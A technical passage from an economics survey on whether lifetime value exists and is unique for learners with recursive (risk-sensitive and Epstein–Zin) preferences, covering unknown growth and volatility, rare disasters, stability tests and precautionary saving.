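A learner with normal beliefs about μ doesn't put any limit on growth. Suppose these beliefs have mean m and variance Aσ². Log consumption n periods ahead then has variance

nσ² + n²Aσ²

The first term comes from the shocks, which are independent and partly cancel out. The second comes from the error in the estimate of μ, which affects growth in every period and so is added n times.

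With power utility, the discounted expected utility of consumption at date n is proportional to

β^n E_0 C_n^(1−γ) = C_0^(1−γ) exp( n [ log β − (γ − 1)m + (γ − 1)²σ²/2 ] + n²(γ − 1)²Aσ²/2 )

Discounting affects only the term in n. Since n² eventually outgrows any multiple of n, the expression goes to infinity for every β and every γ other than 1. Lifetime expected utility is therefore minus infinity if γ is above 1 and plus infinity if it is below 1.

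The problem can be hard to notice. With γ = 10 and the earlier quarterly calibration (β = 0.994, σ = 1.35 percent and an estimate of 0.45 percent), the terms for someone with ten years of data shrink for the first 106 quarters and return to their starting size after 53 years. With a century of data, the return takes 530 years, so if a program added up only the first hundred years, the sum would seem to converge.

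The infinity comes from low values of μ. If μ were known, the sum would be finite only for μ above 0.015 percent a quarter. After a century of data, the learner thinks the chance that μ is below this is less than one in ten billion, but any positive probability of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. Restricting μ to between 0 and 1 percent a quarter, as Collin-Dufresne and colleagues did in their robustness check, would not make the learner's expected utility finite, because it still allows values from 0 to 0.015 percent.

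For a risk-sensitive person with log utility, the same beliefs and the same γ = 10, the value is finite and has the closed form derived earlier. At ψ = 1, log J is linear in μ when μ is known, so it is finite for every μ. The value remains finite when μ is uncertain because the exponential of a linear function has a finite average under a normal distribution. Expected log utility is also finite, because expected log consumption grows only in proportion to n.

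### An unknown volatility

A finite value is harder to get if the person doesn't know σ. Suppose μ is known and the person learns σ² from the data, starting from the usual prior for a variance. The predictive distribution of growth is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with fat tails. As x becomes more negative, the probability of a surprise of size x falls only like a power of |x|, while exp(−(γ − 1)x) grows exponentially. The exponential average is therefore infinite for any γ above 1, and the risk-sensitive value is minus infinity, however patient the person is. More data makes the tails thinner, but the average remains infinite.

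John Geweke made this point about power utility in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), which concludes that expected utility can cease to exist after small changes in the distribution, in prior information or in the assumption that people know the true probabilities. In 2007 Martin Weitzman argued that the fat tails could have a first-order effect on asset prices.

In 2010 Gurdip Bakshi and Georgios Skoulakis replied that the effect disappears if the prior rules out values of σ² above some limit, even a very high one. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues solved their own model numerically with a truncated prior on σ² and found that learning about volatility hardly affected prices. They say this is because people learn σ² faster than μ and because volatility has only a second-order effect on future value.

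To see how high the limit can be, suppose that 40 quarters of data give an estimate of 1.35 percent for σ, that γ = 10 and ψ = 1, and that the agent will learn σ exactly next quarter. The table gives the permanent cut in consumption that would be as bad as not knowing σ.

| Highest σ that the prior allows, % a quarter | Equivalent cut in consumption |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 13.5 | 99% |
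| No limit | 100% |

With a limit of 8 percent, six times the estimate, not knowing σ causes a very small loss, while not knowing μ causes a loss of 43 percent. But at 10 percent and above, the limit determines the answer. If the person cared only about next quarter's consumption, the limit wouldn't matter until it reached about 200 percent a quarter. So Bakshi and Skoulakis's reply holds for almost any limit when only the next period matters, but for a lifetime value with γ = 10 it holds only if the limit is sensible. Choosing a sensible limit isn't hard, since nobody seriously thinks that consumption might have a standard deviation of 10 percent a quarter.

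One could also change the utility function. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* notes that lotteries with infinite expected utility are inconsistent with the axioms of expected utility, so one has to either exclude fat-tailed lotteries or bound utility. It proposes utility functions bounded above and below. With one of these, the contraction argument works whatever the person believes about σ. But such functions are closely linked to relative risk aversion that rises with consumption, so they give up the scale invariance that economists like in power utility.

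### Volatility that changes over time

A value can also fail to exist when the person knows every parameter. Christensen gives an example based on a 2018 model by Frank Schorfheide, Dongho Song and Amir Yaron. Volatility changes over time, and its logarithm h_t follows a stationary normal process:

g_{t+1} = ν + exp(h_t) ε_{t+1}

h_{t+1} = ν_h + ρh_t + σ_h η_{t+1}

The shocks ε and η are independent standard normal draws. Let v = −(γ − 1)z, so that a high v is bad. With log utility the recursion becomes

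v(h) = a + b exp(2h) + β log E[ exp(v(h')) | h ]

where a is a constant and b = β(γ − 1)²/2. Christensen proves that for any γ other than 1 this equation has no solution with a finite average.

Suppose the recursion had a finite solution v. The log of an average of exponentials is at least the average itself, so v(h) is at least a + b exp(2h) + βE[v(h')|h]. Applying this repeatedly shows that v(h) is at least b exp(2h) plus a constant. The recursion then involves the average of exp(b exp(2h')), where h' is normal. The normal density shrinks like exp(−kh'²) for some constant k > 0, too slowly to offset an exponential of an exponential. The average is infinite, so v is infinite in every state.

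If we restrict h to lie between −H and H, the contraction argument applies again and there is exactly one bounded solution, however large H is. But the same lower limit on v shows that the person's value in these solutions falls without bound as H rises. Any program that solves the model on a grid imposes some H, so it will always report a solution, even though the model without that limit has none. In another of Christensen's examples, truncation reduces the number of solutions from two to one.

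Whether the value is finite depends on the details of the volatility process. Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron let the variance itself, rather than the log of volatility, follow a normal process. Christensen shows that a simplified version of their model has a solution.

### A test for Epstein–Zin preferences

When growth is independent over time, the Epstein–Zin value is a constant multiple of consumption, J_t = jC_t. Let G be the certainty equivalent of one period's gross growth, calculated with power utility and risk aversion γ. Substituting into the recursion and solving for j gives

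j^(1−1/ψ) = (1 − β) / (1 − βG^(1−1/ψ))

The left side is positive, so a finite value exists only if βG^(1−1/ψ) is below 1.

Borovička and Stachurski extend this to growth that depends on a changing state. In place of G they use the risk-adjusted growth rate over a very long horizon,

M_C = limit, as n grows, of ( E (C_n/C_0)^(1−γ) )^(1/((1−γ)n))

and their test value is

Λ = β M_C^(1−1/ψ).

When the state stays within a bounded set, a finite value exists if and only if Λ is below 1. That value is unique, and iterating the recursion from any positive starting guess converges to it.

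The test is much less strict than the one in Epstein and Zin's original 1989 article, which uses the highest possible growth rate in place of M_C. With normal shocks there is no highest rate, so the old test always fails for ψ above 1. The new test depends only on the long run, so if consumption fluctuates around a fixed trend, M_C is the trend's growth rate and γ has no effect on whether a value exists.

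In the Bansal–Yaron model with constant volatility, consumption grows about 1.8 percent a year on average. M_C is 1.00045 a month at γ = 7.5 and 0.99964 at γ = 12.5, so the more risk-averse person values this growing economy as if it were slowly shrinking. With γ = 7.5, ψ = 1.5 and β = 0.998, Λ is 0.99815.

Borovička and Stachurski also estimate M_C by simulating thousands of consumption paths, for models where it has no formula. In the Bansal–Yaron case at γ = 7.5, the simulations gave average estimates between 1.00055 and 1.00069, all above the true 1.00045, probably because the samples contain too few of the rare bad paths that dominate the average. This error overstates Λ when ψ is above 1, which is the safe direction, but understates it when ψ is below 1, so a model without a finite value could pass the test.

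### What learning does to the test

In the economy with two growth regimes described earlier, M_C is 1.005 a period, and Λ is 0.9957 at ψ = 1.5 and β = 0.994. The article gives β as 0.998, but 0.994 reproduces its result. With the same growth process but ψ = 1.97 and β = 0.999, taken from a different model, Λ is 1.0015 and the value is not finite.

Hiding the regime does not affect whether a finite value exists. At any horizon n, the learner's expectation of (C_n/C_0)^(1−γ) is a weighted average of the expectations of people who know the starting regime, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Because the economy keeps switching regimes, the starting regime changes these expectations only by a bounded factor. The nth root of that factor tends to 1 as n grows, so M_C is the same for the learner and everyone who knows the starting regime.

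This argument needs a hidden state that keeps changing with known probabilities, so it doesn't cover an unknown constant. Suppose growth is independent over time and its mean is either high or low forever. For γ above 1, the low mean eventually accounts for almost all of the expectation of (C_n/C_0)^(1−γ), however unlikely that mean is. M_C is then the same as if the person knew the mean was low.

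A normal posterior puts no lower bound on the mean, so M_C is zero for any γ above 1. If ψ is also below 1, Λ is infinite. For ψ = 0.5 and γ = 10 in the quarterly calibration, J would be zero if mean growth were known to be below −0.52 percent a quarter. After ten years of data the learner gives this a probability of about three in a million, and that is enough to make J zero today. For ψ below 1, the model therefore needs something like the floor of −0.3 percent a quarter in Collin-Dufresne and colleagues' working paper to have a positive value.

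### Growth that is too fast or too slow

Montrucchio and Stanca explain which kind of failure to expect at each EIS. When ψ is above 1, today's consumption sets a positive lower bound on J_t, so value can't fall to zero, but it can be infinite if consumption grows too fast. When ψ is below 1, today's consumption sets an upper bound on J_t, so value can't be infinite, but it can fall to zero if consumption grows too slowly. At ψ = 0.5 and β = 0.994, for example, the upper bound is about 167 times C_t.

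Montrucchio and Stanca's conditions use growth over one period. Let G_t be the certainty equivalent of next period's consumption divided by today's consumption. A finite value exists if βG_t^(1−1/ψ) stays below 1 by some margin in every state, and none exists if it is at least 1 in every state. (For ψ above 1, uniqueness also requires G_t to stay away from zero.) If the expression is above 1 in some states and below 1 in others, these conditions don't settle the question, and one needs a long-run test like Borovička and Stachurski's. Montrucchio and Stanca's conditions, however, also cover preferences that involve ambiguity. At ψ = 1 the expression equals β whatever the growth rate is, so average growth can't make the value infinite or zero, but the tails of the growth distribution can.

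Montrucchio and Stanca first apply their results to the economy that Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott used in 1985 to show that standard theory can't explain the high return on stocks. Consumption either grows by 5.4 percent in a year or falls by 1.6 percent. With β = 0.95, a unique value exists for every γ up to 10 and every ψ of 0.1 or more except 1, which their non-unit conditions don't cover. They then ask how much growth would have to change in both states for a value to no longer exist. The table uses γ = 10. The first and last rows are their examples, and the other two come from the same condition.

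| EIS | Change in gross growth that leaves no finite value |
|---|---|
| 9.7 or more | 5% higher |
| 1.5 | 16% higher |
| 0.5 | 7% lower |
| 0.2 or less | 3% lower |

They call the changes of 5 and 3 percent relatively small, which seems generous. The 5 percent increase takes average growth from about 2 percent a year to 7 percent, but it destroys the value only at an EIS that few economists would defend. The 3 percent reduction is more worrying because it makes average growth about −1 percent a year, which some countries have had for a decade or more, and some estimates of the EIS are below 0.2.

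A more cautious person has a lower G_t, which helps keep value finite when ψ is above 1 but makes a collapse to zero more likely when ψ is below 1. Montrucchio and Stanca's calculations for Nengjiu Ju and Jianjun Miao's hidden-regime economy, where ψ = 1.5, illustrate the first effect. With smooth ambiguity, no finite value exists if gross growth rises by 8.3 percent and the probability of staying in the bad regime falls from 0.516 to 0.2. Someone who always evaluates next year's consumption under the worse regime has a finite value until growth is about 15.5 percent higher, however persistent the bad regime is.

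Models with very patient people are much closer to the edge. Schorfheide, Song and Yaron's preferences have a monthly β of 0.999 and ψ = 1.97, and Borovička and Stachurski's simulations give a Λ of about 0.9994. They truncate the shocks, and they consider it very likely, but don't prove, that a value exists without truncation. They also solve a version with 27 states for different growth rates and values of ψ. As the parameters approach the point where Λ equals 1, total wealth explodes relative to consumption. The results for ψ = 2.26 are:

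| Average growth, % a year | Wealth, in months of consumption |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2,142 |
| 2.4 | 4,987 |
| 3.0 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| 3.6 | No finite value |

An economy with ordinary growth and one with no finite value therefore differ by less than two percentage points of annual growth. In the quarterly calibration with ten years of data, the standard deviation of a learner's beliefs about annual growth is about 0.85 points, so 3.6 percent is only about two standard deviations above an estimate of 1.8 percent. Working backwards from known-parameter economies requires a finite value in each of them, so the modeller would have to rule out such a growth rate in the prior or choose a lower β or ψ.

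## When the value is unique

A recursion can also have more than one finite solution. The solutions then assign different values to the same consumption stream and may rank plans differently. Because future value enters the stochastic discount factor, they also imply different asset prices. Montrucchio and Stanca give both problems as reasons to care about uniqueness. Uniqueness also matters for econometrics. Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, shows that data can identify the worst-case model and the preference parameters given the reference model, and the key step in the proof is showing that the value function is unique.

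### Solutions that grow with the calendar

Every version of the recursion has some extra solutions. Suppose V_t solves the risk-sensitive recursion, and add κβ^(−t) to it for some constant κ. Constants pass through the entropic certainty equivalent, so

βQ_θ(V_{t+1} + κβ^(−t−1)) = βQ_θ(V_{t+1}) + κβ^(−t)

and the new process solves the recursion too. Expected utility has the same problem. At β = 0.994 the added term doubles every 115 quarters. Value is higher today only because it will be higher still tomorrow, and nothing in consumption ever justifies it. Montrucchio and Stanca describe the same family for Epstein–Zin preferences with ψ = 1.

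The usual way to exclude these solutions is to require that value depend on the state of the economy and not on the date. This doesn't work for someone learning a constant growth rate, because their value depends on the date through A_t. One can instead require that, as data accumulate, the learner's value approach that of a person who knows μ, which forces κ to be zero. Working backwards from a distant date at which the learner knows μ imposes this condition automatically.

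Even among functions of the state alone, there can be two solutions.

### Two values for one economy

Christensen gives an example based on models of rare disasters by Jessica Wachter (2013) and by Bidder and Smith (2018). Consumption grows steadily apart from small normal shocks and occasional disasters that each cut it by about a quarter. The expected number of disasters next month, h_t, changes over time. It is never negative, and a fraction ρ = 0.993 of any deviation from its average remains a month later. A disaster occurs once every 42 years on average. The preferences have ψ = 1, γ = 3.78 and a monthly β of 0.9992.

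As before, let v = −(γ − 1) log(J/C), so that a high v is bad. Guess that v is linear in disaster risk, v(h) = a + bh. Disaster risk follows a gamma process, for which the log of the average of exp(bh_{t+1}) is also linear in h_t, with slope ρb/(1 − cb). The constant c, about 0.0000078, measures how noisy disaster risk is. Matching the terms in h on both sides of the recursion gives

b = k + βρb/(1 − cb)

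where k = 1.39 is the direct effect of next month's disasters. Multiplying through by 1 − cb turns this into a quadratic equation, and both of its roots give valid solutions. Call them shallow and steep.

| | Shallow | Steep |
|---|---|---|
| Slope b | 231.8 | 773.2 |
| log(J/C) | 0.369 − 83.4h | −3.02 − 278h |
| J/C at average disaster risk | 1.23 | 0.028 |
| Share of consumption the person would give up to abolish disasters | 80% | 99.5% |
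| Annual price of risk from news about h | 0.14 | 0.47 |

If someone offered to eliminate disasters in exchange for 90 percent of consumption forever, the person would refuse under the shallow solution and accept under the steep one, even though preferences, beliefs and consumption are identical in the two columns.

A computer would normally find the shallow solution. Christensen shows that repeatedly applying the recursion to a linear guess leads to the shallow solution if the starting slope is below 773.2, and stays at the steep one only if the slope is exactly 773.2. From any higher slope, the guesses keep rising until the exponential average is infinite. If the guess starts at zero, n iterations give the value of a plan whose consumption stops changing after n months, so the shallow solution is the limit of economies with longer and longer finite horizons.

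### Why truncation hides the steep solution

The worst-case probabilities explain why discounting does not rule out the steep solution. They give more weight to months in which disaster risk rises, which changes the persistence of that risk from ρ to ρ/(1 − cb)². Under the shallow solution the worst-case persistence is 0.9966, so disaster risk still returns to an average, though one about twice the true average. Under the steep solution it is 1.0050, so the person fears that disaster risk will grow by half a percent a month without limit, doubling every eleven and a half years. Discounting is only 0.08 percent a month, too little to offset this growth.

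The steep solution supports itself. High disaster risk is terrible because the person expects it to lead to even higher risk, which is worse for the same reason. If disaster risk h can't go above some limit, the chain ends there, and by the contraction argument for bounded utility there is only one bounded solution.

Christensen also proves that the truncated solutions can't converge to the steep one as the limit rises, provided that the chance of leaving the allowed range in a single month goes to zero from every point in it. Solving the model on a grid therefore gives the shallow solution, with no sign that the model as written has another. This is harmless here, unlike in the example with normal log volatility, because the shallow solution is the better answer.

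### Why thin tails leave one solution

Christensen's proof of uniqueness generalises the comparison between worst-case persistence and discounting. In terms of v, the rule T is

(Tv)(x) = β log E[ exp(v(x') − (γ − 1)g') | x ]

where g' is next period's consumption growth.

T is convex, because the log of an average of exponentials is convex. A convex curve lies above its tangent at every point, and so does T. The slope of the tangent at v is β times an expectation under the worst-case probabilities that go with v. Writing E*_v for that expectation, any other guess w satisfies

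Tw − Tv ≥ βE*_v[w − v]

Now suppose that v and w are both solutions. The left side is then w − v, and applying the inequality to itself n times gives

w − v ≥ β^n E*_{v,n}[w − v]

where E*_{v,n} is the worst-case expectation n periods ahead. If the right side shrinks to zero as n grows, w is at least v in every state. Starting from w instead gives the opposite inequality, provided that discounting also wins under w's worst-case probabilities, and the two solutions must be equal.

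In the disaster example, the discount factor times worst-case persistence is 0.9958 at the shallow solution and 1.0042 at the steep one, so discounting outweighs persistence only under the shallow solution's probabilities. Half of the uniqueness argument still holds, and it shows that the steep solution is worse than the shallow one in every state.

For discounting to outweigh the growth of worst-case expectations at every solution, the worst case must not move too much probability to extreme states. Christensen requires the log of the ratio between worst-case and reference probabilities to have thin tails. The worst-case expectation of a thin-tailed function then grows no faster than some power of n, while β^n shrinks geometrically, so any β below 1 is enough.

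It remains to put the condition in terms of something a modeller can check. Let u be the growth of period utility, which is consumption growth when utility is log C_t. The requirement is that for some r,

E exp(K|u|^r) is finite for every K > 0

where the average is over the long-run distribution. When the person knows how the economy moves, a solution exists if this holds with r of at least 1. If it holds with some r above 1, there is exactly one solution among functions that are themselves thin-tailed with an exponent above 1. It also has the highest lifetime value of any solution in the wider class with exponent 1.

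Normally distributed growth satisfies the condition for any r below 2, as does growth whose mean, persistence and volatility depend on an observed regime. The simplified Bansal–Yaron model satisfies it for r below 4/3.

The disaster economy narrowly fails the theorem's condition that the average of exp(−Kg) be finite for every K. With its calibration, the average is finite only up to a K of about 17.5. The recursion uses K = γ − 1 = 2.78 for next month's consumption, so the average is finite over a single month. But the theorem requires every K, because the recursion compounds the exponentials over many months.

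Christensen suggests letting the damage from several disasters in the same month grow less than proportionally with their number. The value is then unique. In this calibration, two disasters strike in the same month about once in 27,000 years, so no data could distinguish the modified model from the original. It is hard to take the steep solution seriously when its existence depends on how damage adds up in such rare months.

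### Uniqueness for a learner

Christensen's theorem for learning covers the recursion with two penalties, in which T1 guards against wrong dynamics and T2 against a wrong posterior:

V_t = U_t + β T2(T1(V_{t+1}))

Growth depends on a hidden state that evolves on its own. A fixed-length list of numbers, such as a mean or a set of probabilities, must summarise the person's beliefs, and the person must update them by the same rule at every date, though it doesn't have to be Bayes' rule. Learning must also have reached its steady state, so that the hidden state and the beliefs about it have a joint long-run distribution.

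Given this, the only further requirement is the thin-tail condition on observed utility growth, with no separate check on the tails of beliefs. The conclusion is the same as without learning for any positive θ_1 and θ_2, and also for θ_1 = ∞, the case in which the person distrusts only the posterior. With θ_1 = θ_2 and log utility, the result covers a learner with Epstein–Zin preferences and ψ = 1. The proof is similar, except that the slope of the recursion is β times an expectation that includes both distortions.

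With hidden regimes, the long-run distribution of growth is a mixture of normal distributions, which satisfies the thin-tail condition for any r below 2 even if volatility also differs between regimes. If the hidden growth rate is instead normal and reverts to a known average, and the Kalman filter is in its steady state, growth is normally distributed and also satisfies the condition. In this second case, when θ_1 = θ_2, the only thin-tailed solution is therefore the one with slope β/(1 − βρ) in the hidden rate's estimated deviation from its average.

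The words "thin-tailed" matter here, because this kind of economy has another solution outside the class. Montrucchio and Stanca find it in the Bansal–Yaron model with constant volatility, setting ψ = 1 and γ = 10. If x is the current deviation of trend growth from its average, the two solutions are

J/C = exp(0.112 + 43.5x)

J/C = exp(−1.22 − 46.5x − 20,510x²)

One can reject the quadratic solution on economic grounds. If two people face the same future shocks, but one starts with trend growth one standard deviation above average and the other one standard deviation below, the first consumes more at every later date. Yet the quadratic solution gives the first a lower J/C than the second, 0.26 against 0.30. The linear solution gives the first a higher J/C, 1.20 against 1.04.

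Christensen's theorem does not cover the quadratic solution because the average of exp(v) over the long-run distribution of x is infinite. In that solution's worst case, deviations of trend growth increase by over 2 percent a month, the same kind of explosion as in the disaster example. A quadratic solution also exists for a person who has to infer x with the steady-state filter, because the same algebra works.

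The theorem does not cover several learning problems. When the average growth rate μ is constant and unknown, it covers only the end point, where the person knows μ. It also excludes a mean that drifts as a random walk, because such a mean has no long-run distribution. In that case, the formula with b = β/(1 − β) is still the only solution that is linear or quadratic in the estimate, since the quadratic solution disappears at ρ = 1.

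Excluding fat tails is a more serious restriction, because there is no finite solution for γ above 1 when σ is unknown and has no upper limit.

### Epstein–Zin preferences with other values of ψ

When ψ ≠ 1, Christensen proves that a solution exists but not that it is unique. If γ and ψ are both above 1 and growth follows a stationary normal process, a solution exists when Borovička and Stachurski's test value Λ is below 1. The uniqueness proof for ψ = 1 doesn't carry over because the slope of the recursion is no longer β times a worst-case expectation. Christensen credits Hansen and José Scheinkman, and separately Ren and Stachurski, with uniqueness results for ψ below 1 and γ of at least 1/ψ.

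Montrucchio and Stanca use concavity instead. Suppose J_t = f(x_t)C_t, with f a bounded function of the state. The recursion turns each guess for f into a new one, and this rule is concave if the certainty equivalent is, as it is for a risk-averse person. If ψ is above 1, the rule also gives a positive value when f is zero, because today's consumption sets a lower bound on J_t. A rising concave curve that starts above zero can cross the diagonal only once. The same idea works for functions, so there is only one solution of this form, as long as growth isn't too fast for one to exist.

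In the disaster economy with ψ = 1.9, this leaves one solution, whereas ψ = 1 gives two. The difference comes from a tiny positive lower bound on J, about three ten-millionths of current consumption. This bound goes to zero as ψ falls towards 1, and at ψ = 1 the steep solution can fall towards zero faster than the shallow one as disaster risk rises.

Even at ψ = 1.9, Montrucchio and Stanca can't exclude solutions that depend on the whole history of the economy as well as its current state. Their condition for excluding them fails because the certainty equivalent of consumption growth approaches zero as disaster risk rises. For ψ below 1, this also means that no solution keeps J/C between two positive numbers.

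Among models with learning, Montrucchio and Stanca's results add most clearly to what is known about Ju and Miao's hidden-regime economy, with smooth ambiguity and ψ = 1.5. Pohl, Schmedders and Wilms had shown that a solution exists, but nobody had proved it unique. Montrucchio and Stanca's condition for existence is that the certainty equivalent of gross growth stays below 1.079 whatever the person believes about the regime. In this economy, the certainty equivalent ranges from 0.968 to 1.019. Because it also stays well above zero, exactly one solution keeps J/C between two positive numbers, and iteration converges to it from any starting guess that does the same.

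| Economy | Solutions of the form f(x)C at ψ = 1 | At other values of ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden regimes | One with f between two positive numbers | One at ψ = 1.5 |
| Rare disasters | Two | One bounded f at ψ = 1.9 |
| Persistent normal growth | Two, one of them thin-tailed | At least one if γ and ψ exceed 1 and Λ is below 1; uniqueness is open |

Most research on long-run risk falls in the open case in the last row. Montrucchio and Stanca's uniqueness argument doesn't apply there because expected growth has no upper limit. They show that no solution keeps J/C bounded when ψ is above 1, but leave open whether there is more than one unbounded solution.

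### Choosing among solutions

When there are two solutions, someone has to choose. Several rules are available:

- Take the stable solution, the one at which discounting beats the worst case.
- Take the one with the highest lifetime value.
- Take the limit of models with a truncated state space.
- Take the limit of long finite horizons.

In the disaster economy, all of these lead to the shallow solution, partly because of convexity. At most one solution can be stable, and if one is, it has the highest lifetime value.

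The best justification for stability comes from reading the recursion as fear of a wrong model. Lifetime value should then equal the discounted sum of expected utility under the worst-case model, plus the entropy penalties. Under the steep solution, expected disaster risk grows faster than discounting shrinks it, so the sum of expected utilities doesn't converge. The steep solution therefore isn't lifetime value, even though it satisfies the recursion.

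Montrucchio and Stanca suggest another rule for ψ ≠ 1, accepting only solutions of the form f(x)C. The rule is convenient and fits the way economists solve these models, but it doesn't help at ψ = 1, where both disaster solutions have that form.

### The dispute in continuous time

In continuous time, researchers have often chosen among solutions with a transversality condition, which requires that value, multiplied by a growing exponential, go to zero in the distant future. An appendix to early work by Darrell Duffie and Epstein includes such a condition. Dang (2021), in *Infinite Horizon Stochastic Differential Utility of Epstein-Zin Type*, argues that it selects the wrong solution when γ and ψ are both above 1, as they are in most asset-pricing models.

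A case without risk shows the problem. Value in this literature is usually V = J^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), which is negative for γ above 1 and close to zero when the person is very well off. With a discount rate of δ a year, the condition is that

e^(kT) E|V_T| goes to zero as T grows, with k = δ(γ − 1)/(1 − 1/ψ)

Suppose γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, so k = 27δ, and let consumption grow at a constant rate g. J is proportional to consumption, so |V_T| shrinks at the rate 9g, and the condition holds only if g is above 3δ. But lifetime value is finite only if g is below 3δ, so the correct value fails the condition whenever it exists.

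The equation has another solution, V = 0 at every date, and this is the one that passes the test. Since V = −J^(−9)/9, it would make the person infinitely well off whatever they consume. Dang calls it "not open to any economic interpretation".

Dang's replacement comes from a finite-horizon result by Seiferling and Seifried, who showed that an Epstein–Zin person's value lies between those of two people with power utility, one with risk aversion γ and the other with risk aversion 1/ψ. Dang makes this ordering part of the definition for an infinite horizon. In the constant-growth example with zero growth, both bounds equal C, so J = C is the only value allowed. This arguably builds much of the answer into the definition, but the ordering holds for every finite horizon, whereas the transversality condition fails even in a very simple economy.

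This approach requires the two power-utility values to be informative. Dang's existence theorem requires finite discounted averages of consumption raised to the powers 2(1 − γ), 2(1 − 1/ψ) and 2(1/ψ − γ), which are −18, 0.67 and −18.7 in the example. For a learner with normal beliefs about a constant growth rate, all three averages are infinite. Measured in units of consumption, the power-utility values are then zero for the person with γ = 10 and infinity for the one with risk aversion 0.67, so every positive J lies between them.

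## Choosing actions while learning

So far the learner has only valued a consumption stream that somebody else fixed. Most people also choose: how much to save, or whether to try a new method at work. Let x be what the person can observe, such as their wealth, let a be an action, and let π now stand for their posterior beliefs. The risk-sensitive recursion with choice is

V(x, π) = max_a { u(x, a) − βθ log E[ exp(−V(x', π')/θ) | x, a, π ] }

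The expectation uses the predictive distribution, and π' is the person's belief after updating π by Bayes' rule on seeing x'. An equation of this form, with a maximum on the right, is called a Bellman equation. Beliefs appear alongside wealth because people with the same wealth but different forecasts should act differently.

In some problems the action has no effect on what the person learns. A household learns the same amount about its average income however much it saves. But a farmer learns about a crop only by planting it, so π' depends on a.

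### When a best rule exists

If period utility is bounded, the contraction argument for a given stream still works. For each action, the right side rises by βc when V rises by c everywhere, and so does the maximum over actions. There is therefore exactly one bounded solution. The person also needs an action that attains the maximum, and one always exists when there are finitely many actions. The general conditions in *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences* (Ren and Stachurski, 2020) are that the set of feasible actions is closed and bounded and varies continuously with the state, and that the right side is continuous. For a learner, this means that similar beliefs must lead to similar forecasts. A rule is then optimal if and only if it picks a maximising action in every state.

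Such a rule is stationary, meaning it depends on x and π but not on the date. Someone learning a constant growth rate will still behave differently after ten years of data than after a hundred, because the state includes A_t.

The Epstein–Zin recursion is not a contraction in general, so Ren and Stachurski use convexity instead, which survives taking a maximum. The risk-sensitive recursion fits the mirror image of this approach. With W = exp(−V/θ), it becomes

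W = min_a exp(−u/θ) (E W')^β

which is concave in W' because β is below 1, and a minimum of concave functions is concave.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2026), in *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming*, cover a hybrid of the two recursions, with Epstein and Zin's time aggregator (known as the CES aggregator) and the entropic certainty equivalent:

V = max_a [ (1 − β) u^(1−1/ψ) + β Q_θ(V')^(1−1/ψ) ]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

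Period utility must lie between two positive numbers. Constants no longer pass through, so the proof uses multiples instead. By the scaling rule, Q_θ(kV') is at most k Q_θ(V') for k above 1. Today's utility doesn't grow with k, so multiplying V' by k multiplies the right side of the recursion by less than k. Suppose V and W are both solutions, and let k be the smallest number for which V ≤ kW everywhere. If k were above 1, applying the recursion to both sides would give V ≤ k'W for some smaller k', which contradicts the choice of k. So V ≤ W, and the same argument with V and W swapped gives W ≤ V, so the two solutions are equal.

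The same reasoning shows that each stationary rule has only one value, which Jaśkiewicz and Nowak need to conclude that the maximising rule is optimal. Their result is useful, but the preferences are hard to recommend in general because they are neither scale invariant nor monotone. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak note that Philippe Weil used an example of these preferences to study precautionary saving.

### Does more caution mean more saving?

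A saver compares a unit of consumption today with R units tomorrow. Under the risk-sensitive recursion the best plan satisfies

u'(c) = βR E*[u'(c')]

unless the person would like to borrow and can't. E* is the expectation under the worst-case probabilities, which put extra weight on outcomes with low future value. When low value simply means low income, those are also the outcomes in which an extra unit is worth most, so a more cautious person saves more.

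In an example from Ma and colleagues, a saver with log utility lives for two periods, β is 0.5, the interest rate is zero, and next period's income is 1 or 2 with equal odds. With cash of 5.62, a risk-sensitive saver with θ = 1 saves 1.00, while an expected-utility saver would save 0.94.

The expected-utility saver would also save 1.00 if their β were 0.520. But the β that matches the cautious saver falls to 0.510 when cash is 8.72, so in this example no single discount factor can reproduce the cautious saver's choices at every level of wealth. Doubt acts more like patience in the linear-quadratic saving problem that Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini studied in 1999, where a lower discount factor exactly offsets more doubt.

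Bommier and Le Grand (2019), in *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings*, claimed that saving always rises with risk aversion if high income today makes high income tomorrow more likely. The savers in their model have monotone recursive preferences, live forever, face a known path of interest rates and may be unable to borrow.

The counterexample from Ma and colleagues has only three periods. Utility is √c, β is 0.75 and the interest rate is zero. The person starts with 2.08 in cash. Income in the middle period is 1 or 1.5625, with equal probability. Whichever occurs, income in the last period is 1 with probability 1/4. Otherwise it is 9 if middle-period income was 1, and 81 if it was 1.5625.

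| θ | Difference in value between high and low middle income | Worst-case probability of low middle income | Saves in the first period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 3.63 | 0.50 | No |
| 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.62 | No |

A high middle income is attractive mainly because of the chance of 81 later. As caution rises, the person gives more weight to the one-in-four chance of getting only 1, which is the same after either middle income, so the difference in value between the two incomes shrinks. As θ falls from 1.44 to 0.91, this difference shrinks so quickly that the low income gets less extra weight, even though the person is more cautious. Savings help most when income is low, so the person stops saving.

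The person with θ = 1.44 saves only about 0.25 percent of their cash. In a numerical example with an infinite horizon, Ma and colleagues find that saving falls by 15 to 25 percent as caution rises, but they had to choose a very unusual income process, with some probabilities of one in 100,000. They don't estimate how often reversals would occur with realistic incomes, but I'd guess they would be rare.

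Much of the original claim still holds. Ma and colleagues study households that can't borrow, hold a single safe asset and face their own income risk, with βR below 1. If income is independent over time, more caution raises saving wherever it was positive, shifts the whole distribution of wealth upward and lowers equilibrium interest rates. If income is persistent, the comparison still holds when the less cautious household is close enough to expected utility, or the more cautious one is cautious enough. In particular, any finite θ gives lower interest rates than expected utility. (With several equilibria, this applies to the highest and the lowest rate.) The comparison can fail only between two intermediate values of θ, where more caution can reduce total saving and raise interest rates.

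A household that is learning its average income is like one with persistent income, because a good year raises its forecast for every later year, even if its income shocks are independent. The theorems assume known probabilities and finitely many income levels, so they don't cover this household directly, and the simpler result for independent income doesn't apply to it either.

### Experiments that reveal opportunities or dangers

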